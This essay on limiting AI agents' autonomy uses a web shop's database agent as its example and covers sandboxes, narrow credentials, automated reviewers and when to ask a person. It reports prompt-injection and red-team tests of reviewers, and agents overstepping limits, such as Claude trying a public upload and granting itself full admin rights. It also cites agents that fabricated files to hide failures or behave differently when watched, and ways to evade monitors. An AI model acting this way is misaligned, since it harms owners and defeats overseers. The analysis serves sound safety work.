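Keeping people in charge doesn't have to mean approving every action. An engineer also stays in charge by setting fixed limits, such as a ban on deleting backups. Other decisions need a person at the moment of action, such as whether to restructure the orders table during the Christmas rush, but these should be few. If a company's 100 agents take 100,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 could do lasting damage, people would see 100 requests a day instead of 100,000, or ten each for a team of ten engineers.

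On the same assumptions, one in ten of those requests would be a grave error. That is a larger share than Anthropic's testers saw, so the engineers would soon learn that the requests were worth reading. The real shares could be quite different, but a change in this direction should help.

Waiting for a person can also do serious harm. Suppose the shop goes down at three on a Saturday morning and the agent could bring it back by restarting the database. If it has to wait for the engineer to wake up, the shop loses a night of orders. A sensible version of limited autonomy would let the agent restart the database, because waiting would do more harm than a restart, which usually leaves the data alone. It would not let the agent delete last month's orders to free disk space without approval, even if that would also bring the shop back.

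The remaining argument is that people should decide in advance what an agent can never do, and should personally make the few other decisions where a mistake would be both serious and permanent. This is narrower than "keep a human in the loop", but it still conflicts with full autonomy, which would let the agent take all of these actions without being asked.

### "Never" and "not yet"

Some opponents of full autonomy would oppose it even for better agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that humans should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most things. The title of another position paper, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), also includes no time limit. Others would give agents more autonomy as the evidence improves, so it matters a great deal to them how rising capability affects each part of the argument.

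More capable agents fail less often. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from Epoch's test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. People will probably stop checking one kind of task after another, as Epoch did with its charts, and they will be right to. But more capable agents will also take more actions, so the number of grave errors may fall more slowly than the rate per action.

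Making an agent more capable doesn't make a deleted record recoverable. A more careful agent might take a backup first, but a more capable agent can also do permanent harm that a weak one couldn't. An agent that could barely use a command line would not have broken into anyone's systems, whatever the misconfiguration.

The evidence is mixed on whether an agent will pursue what its user wants. OpenAI calls Astra its best-aligned model and says it caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier model in a test with tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but the test was OpenAI's own, and fewer misaligned outcomes doesn't mean none. However, METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because they weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another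 METR publication, warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Low capability will stop being a reason for calm as models improve, and the people relying on it may not notice exactly when. Developers would then need positive evidence that their models are aligned, which METR didn't find in Anthropic's report.

Better models also leave open who is responsible for the damage agents cause. Courts, insurers and contracts could settle this while agents are still mediocre, or it could remain unsettled even when agents are excellent.

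Keeping people in charge for now is therefore the better-supported position for most work, though how long they should stay in charge will differ from task to task. The web shop's engineer may stop reading the agent's database queries within a year or so. She would need much better evidence, and a copy of the orders that the agent can't reach, before she let it delete the backups without asking.

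## Reversibility, reach and ease of checking: limits that leave an agent able to work

To keep control of decisions where a mistake would be serious and permanent, people need to identify those decisions in advance. They can do this mostly by looking at three properties of an action. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo the action's effects. Reach is how much the action could affect if it went wrong, from one scratch file to a whole company. Ease of checking is how quickly and reliably someone can find out whether the action did what it should.

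*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task, including reversibility and "verifiability", its word for ease of checking. It classes making a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an email to an outsider as irreversible, and drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible. Instead of reach, it uses criticality, which covers how important a task is and how bad failure would be. Reach is easier to estimate, because an engineer can list what a login gives access to without guessing how bad each outcome would be.

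An agent's reach tends to grow with its autonomy. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research, describes this progression. A code-completion tool affects the line someone is writing. An agent that runs commands can affect the developer's machine and the services connected to it, and one that works without step-by-step approval can affect shared infrastructure and production systems.

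When Anthropic graded flagged sessions for harm, it combined reversibility and reach in one scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A single score is useful for counting incidents, but to prevent them it helps to consider reversibility, reach and ease of checking separately, because they have different remedies. A backup makes a deletion reversible, a login with fewer permissions reduces reach, and a good test makes checking easier.

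### Four hard cases

A sent email can't be undone, but it may reach one person or thousands. The web shop's agent might write to one supplier about a late delivery, or send all 8,000 customers a discount code that takes off 90% instead of 9%. Either message is easy to check, since reading a draft takes half a minute. It makes sense for the agent to draft every mass mailing and a person to send it, while the agent sends routine replies to single customers without review.

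A backup often makes a database change reversible, but it restores the data only as they stood when it ran. If the shop's backup runs at two in the morning and the agent damages the orders table at four in the afternoon, restoring the backup loses fourteen hours of orders. Subtle damage is worse, because if the agent corrupts one delivery address in fifty, nobody may notice for a month, and by then the shop may have overwritten every good backup. So reversibility depends partly on ease of checking. It also depends on who can delete the backup, and in the web shop the agent can, through the engineer's login.

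Uploading code to a public site takes a second, and taking the page down doesn't remove the copies that strangers have made. The shop can replace a leaked password within the hour, but it can't make a leaked customer list secret again. An upload command may look much the same whether the destination is public or private, so Anthropic now has its automated reviewer check the destination first. In one near miss at the company, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

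A one-line edit to login code is probably the easiest of the four to misjudge, because the engineer can reverse it in seconds. While the new line is live, it could let anyone into any account, and restoring the old one doesn't undo what an intruder has read. Tests may not catch the mistake, since they usually confirm that the right password works and a wrong one fails, and the mistake may lie in a case nobody thought to test. The number of changed lines is therefore a poor guide to risk. Jha and colleagues recommend quick review for routine updates and closer scrutiny for changes to logins, encryption, infrastructure and the pipelines that release code.

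### Two questions about a task

In *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a guide from the software company PostHog, Yoon (2026) reduces the decision to whether the agent's work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo.

If work is easy to check and easy to undo, the agent can run by itself, though Yoon thinks only small tasks qualify so far. If it is hard to check and hard to undo, the agent should only assist. When work is hard to check but easy to undo, such as making code more readable, the agent produces drafts and a person judges them. When it is easy to check but hard to undo, the agent does the work and a final safety check comes before release. Yoon puts most of today's programming in this last group.

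A PostHog engineer had an agent rewrite the program that interprets every database query at the company. He barely read the code, because he could check the results automatically. A mistake would still have been serious, so the new program first ran in shadow mode (alongside the old one, without affecting anybody) and then took over in stages. Another engineer had to change an assumption built into every feature flag (a switch that turns part of a product on or off for some users). He did the risky core by hand and had agents copy the new logic into the company's JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Flutter tools.

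The rule is quick to apply and gets most of these cases right, but it classifies whole tasks, and a single task can involve very different actions. "Make it faster" passes both tests because anyone can time a page and restore an old query, yet that task led the web shop's agent to the backups. The engineer therefore has to ask the two questions again for each kind of action the task might involve.

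The rule also does not include reach as a separate factor. A wrong price on every product is easy to spot and takes a minute to correct, but the shop may have to honour an hour of orders. Work that is hard to check but easy to undo is also riskier than it sounds, because people can't undo a mistake they haven't noticed. Yoon deals with this by keeping such work in draft until a person has approved it.

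A better model makes fewer mistakes, so Yoon goes a bit too far in saying that the right amount of delegation has nothing to do with the model. But a better model doesn't make a given mistake less harmful, and an engineer can judge the possible damage much more easily than the chance of a mistake.

### What each limit prevents and what it costs

A sandbox limits the damage from an agent's mistakes without anyone having to judge them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code that sets two limits. One stops commands from changing files outside the project folder, and the other lets them connect only to approved servers. Both are necessary because an agent with an open network could send private files out, and an agent that could change any file could get around the network limits. The operating system enforces both, so they also apply to any script the agent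 starts. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

Anthropic warns that a sandboxed agent can still leak what it can read over any connection the sandbox allows, and can still damage project files it has permission to change. The built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so users who want to sandbox the whole program need a container or a virtual machine. The main drawback is upkeep, since someone has to widen the sandbox whenever the work needs a new tool or server. OpenAI (2026) manages this centrally for its own staff. Codex can reach the destinations on one list, can't reach those on another, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

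Narrow credentials are logins that work only for the job at hand. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the agent never holds the real login to the code repository. A program outside the sandbox attaches the login only after checking that the agent is sending code to the one branch it should be changing. This limits the damage even if the agent has completely misunderstood its task. Narrow credentials do cause some waiting. Anthropic found that 12% of the times Claude Code stopped by itself, it was to request missing credentials or access. Letting the agent choose its own access is a poor way to save that time. When someone at Anthropic wanted read-only access to billing, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

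An agent that is separated from the production system works on a copy. The web shop's agent can then try three indexes, break the orders table and start again without any customer noticing. The copy has to be about as large as the original, or a query that is fast in the test may be slow in the shop. Someone also has to remove customers' names and addresses from the copy and refresh it now and then, which makes this one of the more expensive limits for a small company.

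Backups turn a permanent loss into a few hours of disruption, provided that the agent can't delete them and somebody has tried restoring one. They take up storage and need a little attention, and they don't protect against leaks. For program code, version control provides the same protection with almost no extra storage or effort by recording every saved change, which is why Anthropic allows edits inside the project folder without review.

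Approving a plan instead of each step catches misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix, and people reject plans far more readily than requests to approve single steps. It takes a few minutes at the start of each job. But an agent discovers things along the way that the plan didn't cover. Automated reviewers also have trouble determining what a user has agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to overwrite the shared history. A good plan therefore lists the risky actions it permits and requires the agent to ask before taking any others.

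There are some actions an agent should never take, whatever anyone says in the conversation. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes checking for these first. The program blocks whatever is on a forbidden list, allows whatever is on a low-risk list, and sends only the rest to a person. Anthropic's reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Broad rules block harmless work, however, and very detailed ones are tedious to maintain. A rule against one command also doesn't cover every other way to get the same result, so it is safer to withhold the login for the shop's backups than to forbid the word "delete".

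An agent can also stop on its own when it is unsure. This needs no setup, but models differ widely in when they stop. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. They told each model how accurate such predictions usually were, then had it either act on its answer or hand the case to a person. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its chance of being right passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, held back until about 91%. When the researchers left out the accuracy figures, models overestimated their accuracy in two thirds of the comparisons.

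These models are small or old by now, and predicting a loan decision isn't much like running a command. But the experiment also points to a remedy, because GPT-5-mini went from making the right choice 64.7% of the time to 87.1% once the researchers gave it more time to reason and told it that an error counted four times as much as a question. The web shop's engineer could likewise write down what an hour offline costs. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so replacing the prompts with a reviewer may also remove some of the agent's own stops.

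Spending and time caps are the simplest limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a spending cap in its rule for involving a person, which applies when the agent's chance of success is too low, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a set budget. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for contact between agents and people, also hands the task to a person when an agent gets stuck in a loop or exceeds a maximum number of steps. Caps stop a malfunctioning agent from running all night and wasting a few thousand dollars. However, they sometimes interrupt a long job that was going well, and they don't prevent deletions, which are too quick and inexpensive to reach a cap.

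### What a user sees of an automated reviewer

The user usually doesn't have to do anything. Even when the reviewer refuses an action, the refusal and the reason go to the agent first. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can approve a refused action by picking it from a list. According to OpenAI, this permits one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still checks it and can refuse again.

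*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals, and the other 3 reached the user.

With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. At the rate in the snapshot, an engineer whose agent takes 1,000 actions a day would get a request about twice a week, which is rare enough to give each one proper attention. Interruptions are this rare mainly because the sandbox handled more than nine in ten actions before the reviewer did anything. Finding out how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes would require tests with known dangers, because the snapshot doesn't show this.

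| Reviewer | Test | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Invented cases of an overeager agent | 90.3% |
| Codex | Invented prompt injections of three kinds | 99.3% |
| Codex | A harder set of monitoring cases | 96.1% |
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions at Anthropic | 83% |
| Claude Code | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 89% |
| Claude Code | Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 93% |

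The companies used different tests, so the table can't show whose reviewer is better. The 83% deserves particular weight because it comes from real mistakes by agents trying to help, though there were only 52 of them. Anthropic published that figure in March and has since changed the reviewer. The version it tested wrongly refused 0.4% of actions on ordinary work. OpenAI's 99.3% falls to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues include destructive deletions and tampering with data. They say the reviewer let those cases through mainly because they weren't serious enough to block.

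Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking Claude Code's reviewer on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the final attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the reviewer caught about half of those it had missed before, so the improvement extended beyond known examples.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. With permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves rather than Anthropic's reviewer. Codex's reviewer seems to have mattered more, since 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access.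 The test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly afterwards.

The results of all these tests depend on what the testers chose to try. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher miss rates when Claude Code was given deliberately ambiguous tasks.

Both vendors acknowledge the limits of their systems. Anthropic says auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped, and they don't expect such systems ever to offer firm guarantees. They add that a reviewer gives little protection against a model that hides its intentions, because the model could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, which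 the reviewer doesn't check.

These weaknesses support Willison's preference for agents that can't reach anything harmful. Withholding the password to the backups protects them even if the agent, the reviewer and the engineer all misjudge the same command, and it doesn't hinder an agent that never needed the password. Some jobs, such as answering customers' emails, can't be done without dangerous access, and a reviewer is worth having for those.

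### When to ask a person

An agent should ask a person a question if doing so prevents more harm, on average, than it costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju start with the simplest version of this rule, in which the agent asks whenever its chance of being wrong multiplied by the cost of an error exceeds the cost of the person's time. If a question costs $1 and an error costs $50, the agent should act alone when it is at least 98% sure.

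That version assumes the person always answers correctly. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) accounts for the checker's reliability, but its checker is a more senior agent that takes over the work. If we ignore the resources needed to finish the job, the junior agent should never ask a senior that is no more reliable than itself, however large the possible loss.

A person answering an approval prompt doesn't redo the work and can only stop it. For approvals, the rule therefore becomes:

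ask if chance of harm × chance the person catches it × loss > cost of asking

Suppose that one in 200 actions of a certain kind would do harm, and that a check costs $1, or one minute of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. The losses in the table are also assumptions. The catch rates come from the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The reviewer missed 11.0% of the dangerous commands, and people caught 5.2% of the ones the reviewer missed.

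| Situation | Calculation | Value of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 loss | 0.5% × 13.6% × $50 | 3 cents | No |
| $200,000 loss | 0.5% × 13.6% × $200,000 | $136 | Yes |
| $200,000 loss, after a reviewer | 0.5% × 11.0% × 5.2% × $200,000 | About $6 | Yes |

On these assumptions, asking a person to approve an action is worth the cost once the possible loss exceeds about $1,500, or about $35,000 if a reviewer has already allowed the action. So a person should still decide on the most serious actions, even when this adds little to the reviewer's check, but almost no other action should need a person's approval.

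By the same numbers, an approval is weak as the only protection. The expected loss from the $200,000 action is $1,000 each time the agent takes it. Asking a person reduces that by $136, to $864. A reviewer reduces it by $890, and using both still leaves about $104. If a backup that the agent can't touch would cut the $200,000 loss to $2,000 (another assumption), the expected loss falls to $10 even if nobody checks the action. An engineer who has only an afternoon for safety work should therefore start with the backup.

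She can also make each question worth more. If a rare request in plain language, sent to the person responsible, raised her catch rate after the reviewer's check from 5.2% to 50%, each question would be worth about $55 instead of $6. The 50% is an assumption that nobody has tested, but people did much better than 13.6% when they supervised an assistant that made its requests in plain language.

The $1 is too low when several agents share one person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this case mathematically. Each question has a cost for the interruption and a cost for the answer, and the agent's task, and perhaps other agents' tasks, may have to wait. They prove that no ranking that scores each task separately can always pick the best question to answer first, because the right choice depends on the rest of the queue.

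Their model also suggests that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the person can answer while it carries on. The agent should keep looking for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other cut total costs by 18–31% compared with common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that people always answer correctly, so it doesn't account for the fatigue that makes the fiftieth question less useful than the first.

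The rule has two other gaps. It leaves out the harm from waiting or from wrongly refusing a good action, which can be large when the shop is already down. It also counts a $200,000 loss as only 4,000 times worse than a $50 one. If losing the orders would close the shop, the owner should give that loss more weight than its dollar value.

### The database job, solved

The engineer can now set up the job so that "make it faster" is a safe instruction. She puts the agent in a sandbox with the project folder and a copy of the database with no real names. She gives it a login that can only read the live database's list of slow queries. She sends the backups to a separate account that the agent's login can't open. She sets a cap of two hours and $40 of model use, leaves the automated reviewer on, and asks for a plan before any change to the live shop.

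| Action | Can she undo it? | Reach | Is it easy to check? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the query | Yes, in a minute | The copy | Yes, with tests and a timer | The agent |
| Try an index on the copy | Yes | The copy | Yes, with a timer | The agent |
| Release the new query | Yes, but some customers will have seen it | Every customer | Mostly | The agent prepares it, and a few visitors get it first |
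| Add the index to the live database | Yes, but not the sales it may block | Every new order | Yes, from timings on the copy | The engineer, in the plan |
| Delete old backups | No | Every past order | No | The engineer, because the agent has no access |

The agent reads the code, finds the slow query and tries several fixes on the copy. Its first attempt fails a test for sold-out products. After an hour it presents a short plan with the new query, the index, the time each page took before and after, and a note that the live database is running out of disk space. She changes one line to schedule the index build for five on Sunday morning, because on some databases building an index blocks new orders until it finishes.

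The index is a borderline case for the rule. If a blocked table would cost $2,000 in sales, and the chance of harm is again 0.5%, a separate prompt would be worth $1.36 without a reviewer and about 6 cents with one. But she is already reading the plan, so checking the index takes a few seconds and doesn't interrupt her. For the disk space, she tests a recent backup and then deletes two old ones by hand, or buys a bigger disk.

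The limits put only the live index and the backups out of the agent's reach that afternoon. Suppose setting them up takes her half a day, and each job then takes ten minutes of her attention instead of the forty she would need to approve forty commands properly. She recovers the setup time after eight jobs. She can also relax some of the limits later if the agent's record justifies it.

The companies' figures suggest that these limits cause little disruption once in place. In OpenAI's snapshot, 9,993 of 10,000 actions went ahead as proposed. At Anthropic's measured false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent taking 1,000 actions a day would meet about four mistaken refusals, and most would need only one retry. Anthropic also had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents on its API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a person who approved only irreversible actions would see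 about eight requests per thousand actions, though Claude saw each action in isolation and may have misjudged some. Business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, according to Anthropic, although the keenest teams may have adopted it first.

The limits hinder an agent far more when its job is to change the live system. An agent that repairs outages can't do much with a copy of the database and a read-only login. The engineer would have to let it make a few specific changes to the live shop, such as restoring yesterday's code, and any other repair would have to wait for her.

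## Trust: when an agent should be given more freedom

Suppose the web shop's agent has finished 300 small database jobs, and the engineer has found no fault in any of them. She still spends ten minutes checking each job, which costs the shop $10, and she would like to stop. The right decision depends on how much she has learned about the agent from those 300 jobs.

Trust here means justified reliance on an agent for a given kind of task. Evidence that an agent rewrites queries well is a reason to rely on it for that task, but not for managing backups. Automation researchers call the goal "appropriate reliance", a phrase from the title of a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See. People can fall short of it by never ceasing to check a reliable agent or by leaving an unreliable one unsupervised.

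Habit and convenience are easy to mistake for trust, because they also lead people to stop checking. An engineer who approves 300 requests without reading them has learned only that nothing went wrong badly enough for her to notice. Convenience can lead people to grant even broader permissions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had written a rule allowing every command that begins with "python", presumably because they were tired of the prompts. A Python command can delete a folder or send it to a stranger, so no list of harmless past commands could justify that rule.

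Asking engineers what would make them start checking an agent's work again can help show whether their trust is based on evidence. Those who rely on evidence can usually name something, such as two bad queries in a month.

### Widening freedom in steps

One reason to expand an agent's freedom gradually is that the most relevant evidence comes from letting it do this shop's own jobs while somebody checks the results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. A vendor also can't test its agent on this shop's database.

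The other premise is that increasing an agent's freedom in small steps limits losses. If the engineer misjudges the agent, she loses only what the latest step put at risk, not everything her login can access. So she should give the agent more freedom as its track record grows, and less when it fails.

In the web shop, the agent starts by rewriting queries on a copy of the database, and the engineer reads each one. After a run of good rewrites, she accepts any query that passes the tests. Next, she lets the agent release new queries to a few visitors without asking, and she reviews every release the next morning. If that goes well, she might let it add indexes to the live database early on Sundays. She never lets it delete backups, because none of its earlier work is similar enough to count as practice.

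Giving an agent full access on the first day produces evidence about its reliability quickly, but exposes the shop to the full damage from every unexpected mistake. Approving every step forever produces plenty of evidence that nobody uses. The gradual approach is weakest when the agent moves from one step to the next, because 300 good query rewrites are only weak evidence that it can safely change a live table. Each new freedom therefore has to begin under supervision.

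### How much a clean record proves

Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean record, statisticians commonly look for the value of p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After an agent completes 300 tasks without a failure, its failure rate could still be about 1%. An agent that fails on average once in every hundred tasks has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of completing 300 without one. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures is about 3 divided by the number of tasks. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

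The engineer can stop checking when the loss she might suffer per task is smaller than the cost of a check:

3/n × loss from a failure < cost of checking one task

Suppose a failed query rewrite costs $500. After 300 clean tasks, the expected loss is at most about $5 a task, less than the $10 it costs to check one, so she can stop checking. The table shows how many clean tasks she would need for larger losses, and how long they would take at 20 tasks a day and 250 working days a year.

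| Loss from one failure | Clean tasks needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 150 | 8 working days |
| $2,000 | 600 | 6 weeks |
| $200,000 | 60,000 | 12 years |

The quickest way to give an agent more freedom is to reduce the loss it could cause. If a backup that the agent can't touch cuts the possible loss from $200,000 to $2,000, the wait falls from twelve years to six weeks.

The 3/n figure is deliberately cautious. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the best single estimate after n clean tasks would be about 1/n. Even an engineer who acted on that estimate would need 20,000 clean tasks, or four years' worth, before leaving the $200,000 job unchecked.

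The same method shows when to take freedom back. One failure in 300 tasks raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. At $500 per failure, the expected loss is about $8 per task, which is still less than a check costs. A second failure raises the limit to 2.1% and the expected loss to just over $10, so checking becomes worthwhile again. But if the first failure costs the shop $5,000, her $500 estimate was wrong and she has to redo the calculation.

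All of this assumes that she notices every failure. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people found and fixed 39% of the silent defects in an agent's code. If the engineer does no better, the real failure rate could still be about 2.6% after 300 jobs in which she found nothing wrong. This doesn't change when she should stop checking, because the higher possible failure rate is offset by each check preventing only 39% of the losses. But her expected loss after she stops could be up to $13 a task instead of $5. If that is too much, she needs a better test or a way to make failures less expensive, because more checks of the same quality won't help enough.

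### When past tasks stop being a guide

The formula also assumes that tasks are independent and similar, and that the agent stays the same. All three assumptions fail fairly often.

Copies of one program tend to fail together. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, described an example in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. On April 11, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. The same thing happened five times on April 19, probably because the cars shared a weakness that the day's roadworks exposed. Likewise, 300 clean jobs by ten copies of the shop's agent may be weak evidence of reliability if none of the jobs tested a weakness that all ten share.

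An agent's track record can stop applying when its tasks change, and people may not notice. A request to "make it faster" might mean rewriting a query on Monday and changing how the shop stores orders on Friday. Both look like database jobs, so someone counting carelessly would include both in the same record of 300 jobs.

Vendors also replace their models. If a new one arrives every 80 working days, the shop never collects more than 1,600 tasks on the same model. At $10 a check, a record of that size justifies leaving the agent unchecked only where a failure costs less than about $5,300. The old record still has some value because a new model is usually better on average, but the new model may make different mistakes. The engineer can build a new record faster by having the model redo a few hundred old jobs on the copy of the database, since she already knows what good answers to those jobs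 look like.

An agent that behaves differently when watched causes the most trouble, because no amount of supervised work then predicts how it will work unsupervised. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which agents hid their failures by fabricating files or replacing sources they couldn't reach. They warn that an agent could confine its problems to work it predicts its overseer won't inspect. Letting the agent work without prompts, keeping a log it can't edit, and checking jobs at random afterwards helps more than adding visible supervision, which doesn't solve the problem. Checking one job in ten costs $1 per job on average, and the agent can't tell which jobs will be checked. Random checks suit work the shop can reverse, since they come after the action.

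### Waymo loses the freeway and keeps the streets

Driverless cars differ from office agents, but Waymo has publicly had to earn and give up freedom one kind of road at a time. For more than a year, it gave freeway rides only to employees and their guests, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. It opened them to the public in November 2025. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 after the construction-zone incidents and began restoring them on July 29, first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

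The fix didn't work. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed the company's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

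Waymo kept driving on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week, and kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The regulator could accept those figures and still restrict the cars, because the relevant measure here is how many road closures the cars have met and how often they drove into them, rather than how many miles they have driven.

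Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. California acted on near misses, which are far more common than disasters, so they give an earlier warning. To regain its earlier freedom, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Hale (2026) reported on November 28, in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, that the company still had no final fix.

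Waymo changed its software, gave its cars more freedom again in July, and had the same kind of failure a few months later. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo changes its software and vehicles so constantly that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. That applies whether those miles look reassuring or alarming. After a repair, it makes sense to treat the system as new for the task that failed.

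### Two coding agents that loosen control over time

Coding agents have no such regulator, so their users or the software must adjust their autonomy. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built a coding agent that adjusts its own autonomy based on its developer's feedback. They first surveyed 21 programmers, nearly all very experienced. Eleven wanted an agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up.

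Hedwig first checks each proposed action against fixed rules, such as a ban on editing a certain folder. If no rule decides the case, a small statistical model scores the action from 13 features, including the size of the change, how much it could affect, how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes, and whether earlier ones failed their tests. In the paper's example, actions scoring above 0.90 go ahead without notice, those between 0.20 and 0.90 go ahead but are listed in a summary for later inspection, and those below 0.20 wait for the developer. Each decision the developer makes adjusts the model slightly, so Hedwig becomes less likely to request approval for changes to a minor file after five approvals, and more likely to request it for an important file after three refusals.

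She can also revoke Hedwig's freedom on one topic and leave the rest in place. If she revokes it for the shop's public interface, Hedwig asks her about every future change there, whatever she approved before. This comes close to granting trust by type of task.

There is little evidence that Hedwig works. Shukla and colleagues invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, trained Hedwig on 20 made-up decisions from each, and ran two small programming tasks once. Another AI model judged that the cautious developer would want to see four of the 11 file changes in those tasks. Hedwig asked about all four and two more, while Claude Code, working from written instructions, asked about two of the four. The permissive developer wanted to see none, but Hedwig still asked four times. No real developer has taken part in a test, and the tasks included no dangerous actions.

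One published number is also the opposite of what we would expect. By the paper's own definition, training on the cautious developer's decisions made risky kinds of change count slightly more towards automatic approval. This could be a labelling error or a side effect of how the features overlap, but someone should explain it before anyone relies on the method.

A deeper problem with learning from approvals is that an approval doesn't show that the action was right. Hedwig relaxes some of its checks when a developer has approved at least 90% of past actions. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, so a typical user could meet that threshold. A developer who approves prompts without reading them would also lead Hedwig to ask less often. Hedwig counts failed tests too, which helps, but it doesn't yet account for whether a change can be undone.

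The Brazilian firm Zup lets its developers decide how much freedom to give its coding agent. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeGen, which the company's engineers built for their colleagues. In approval mode, the agent reads files freely, but a developer confirms every file edit and command. In autonomous mode, it works with few interruptions. The engineers saw most people start in approval mode and switch as their confidence grew, each at their own pace.

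The team reports what it noticed, but doesn't say how many developers switched or how soon, or compare failures before and after. So nobody can tell whether the developers had learned that CodeGen was reliable or had tired of confirming things. Either explanation could also account for the rise in auto-approval among experienced Claude Code users. CodeGen also has one switch for all kinds of work, so a developer who trusts it to fix tests has to trust it with everything else that the remaining rules allow. Pinto and colleagues recognise this and ask whether a future version could set supervision by the task's complexity, the agent's past success and how easily someone could reverse the action.

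When they blocked the tool that deletes files, the agent could still delete the same files with a typed command. A company that widens one permission should therefore check what else the change allows.

### Freedom that nobody takes back

The engineers at Zup describe moving only from more supervision to less. This shift can happen quickly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had resolved not to give Codex full access to his computer, but changed his mind after two hours. He explained that "the agent seems to really do reasonable things".

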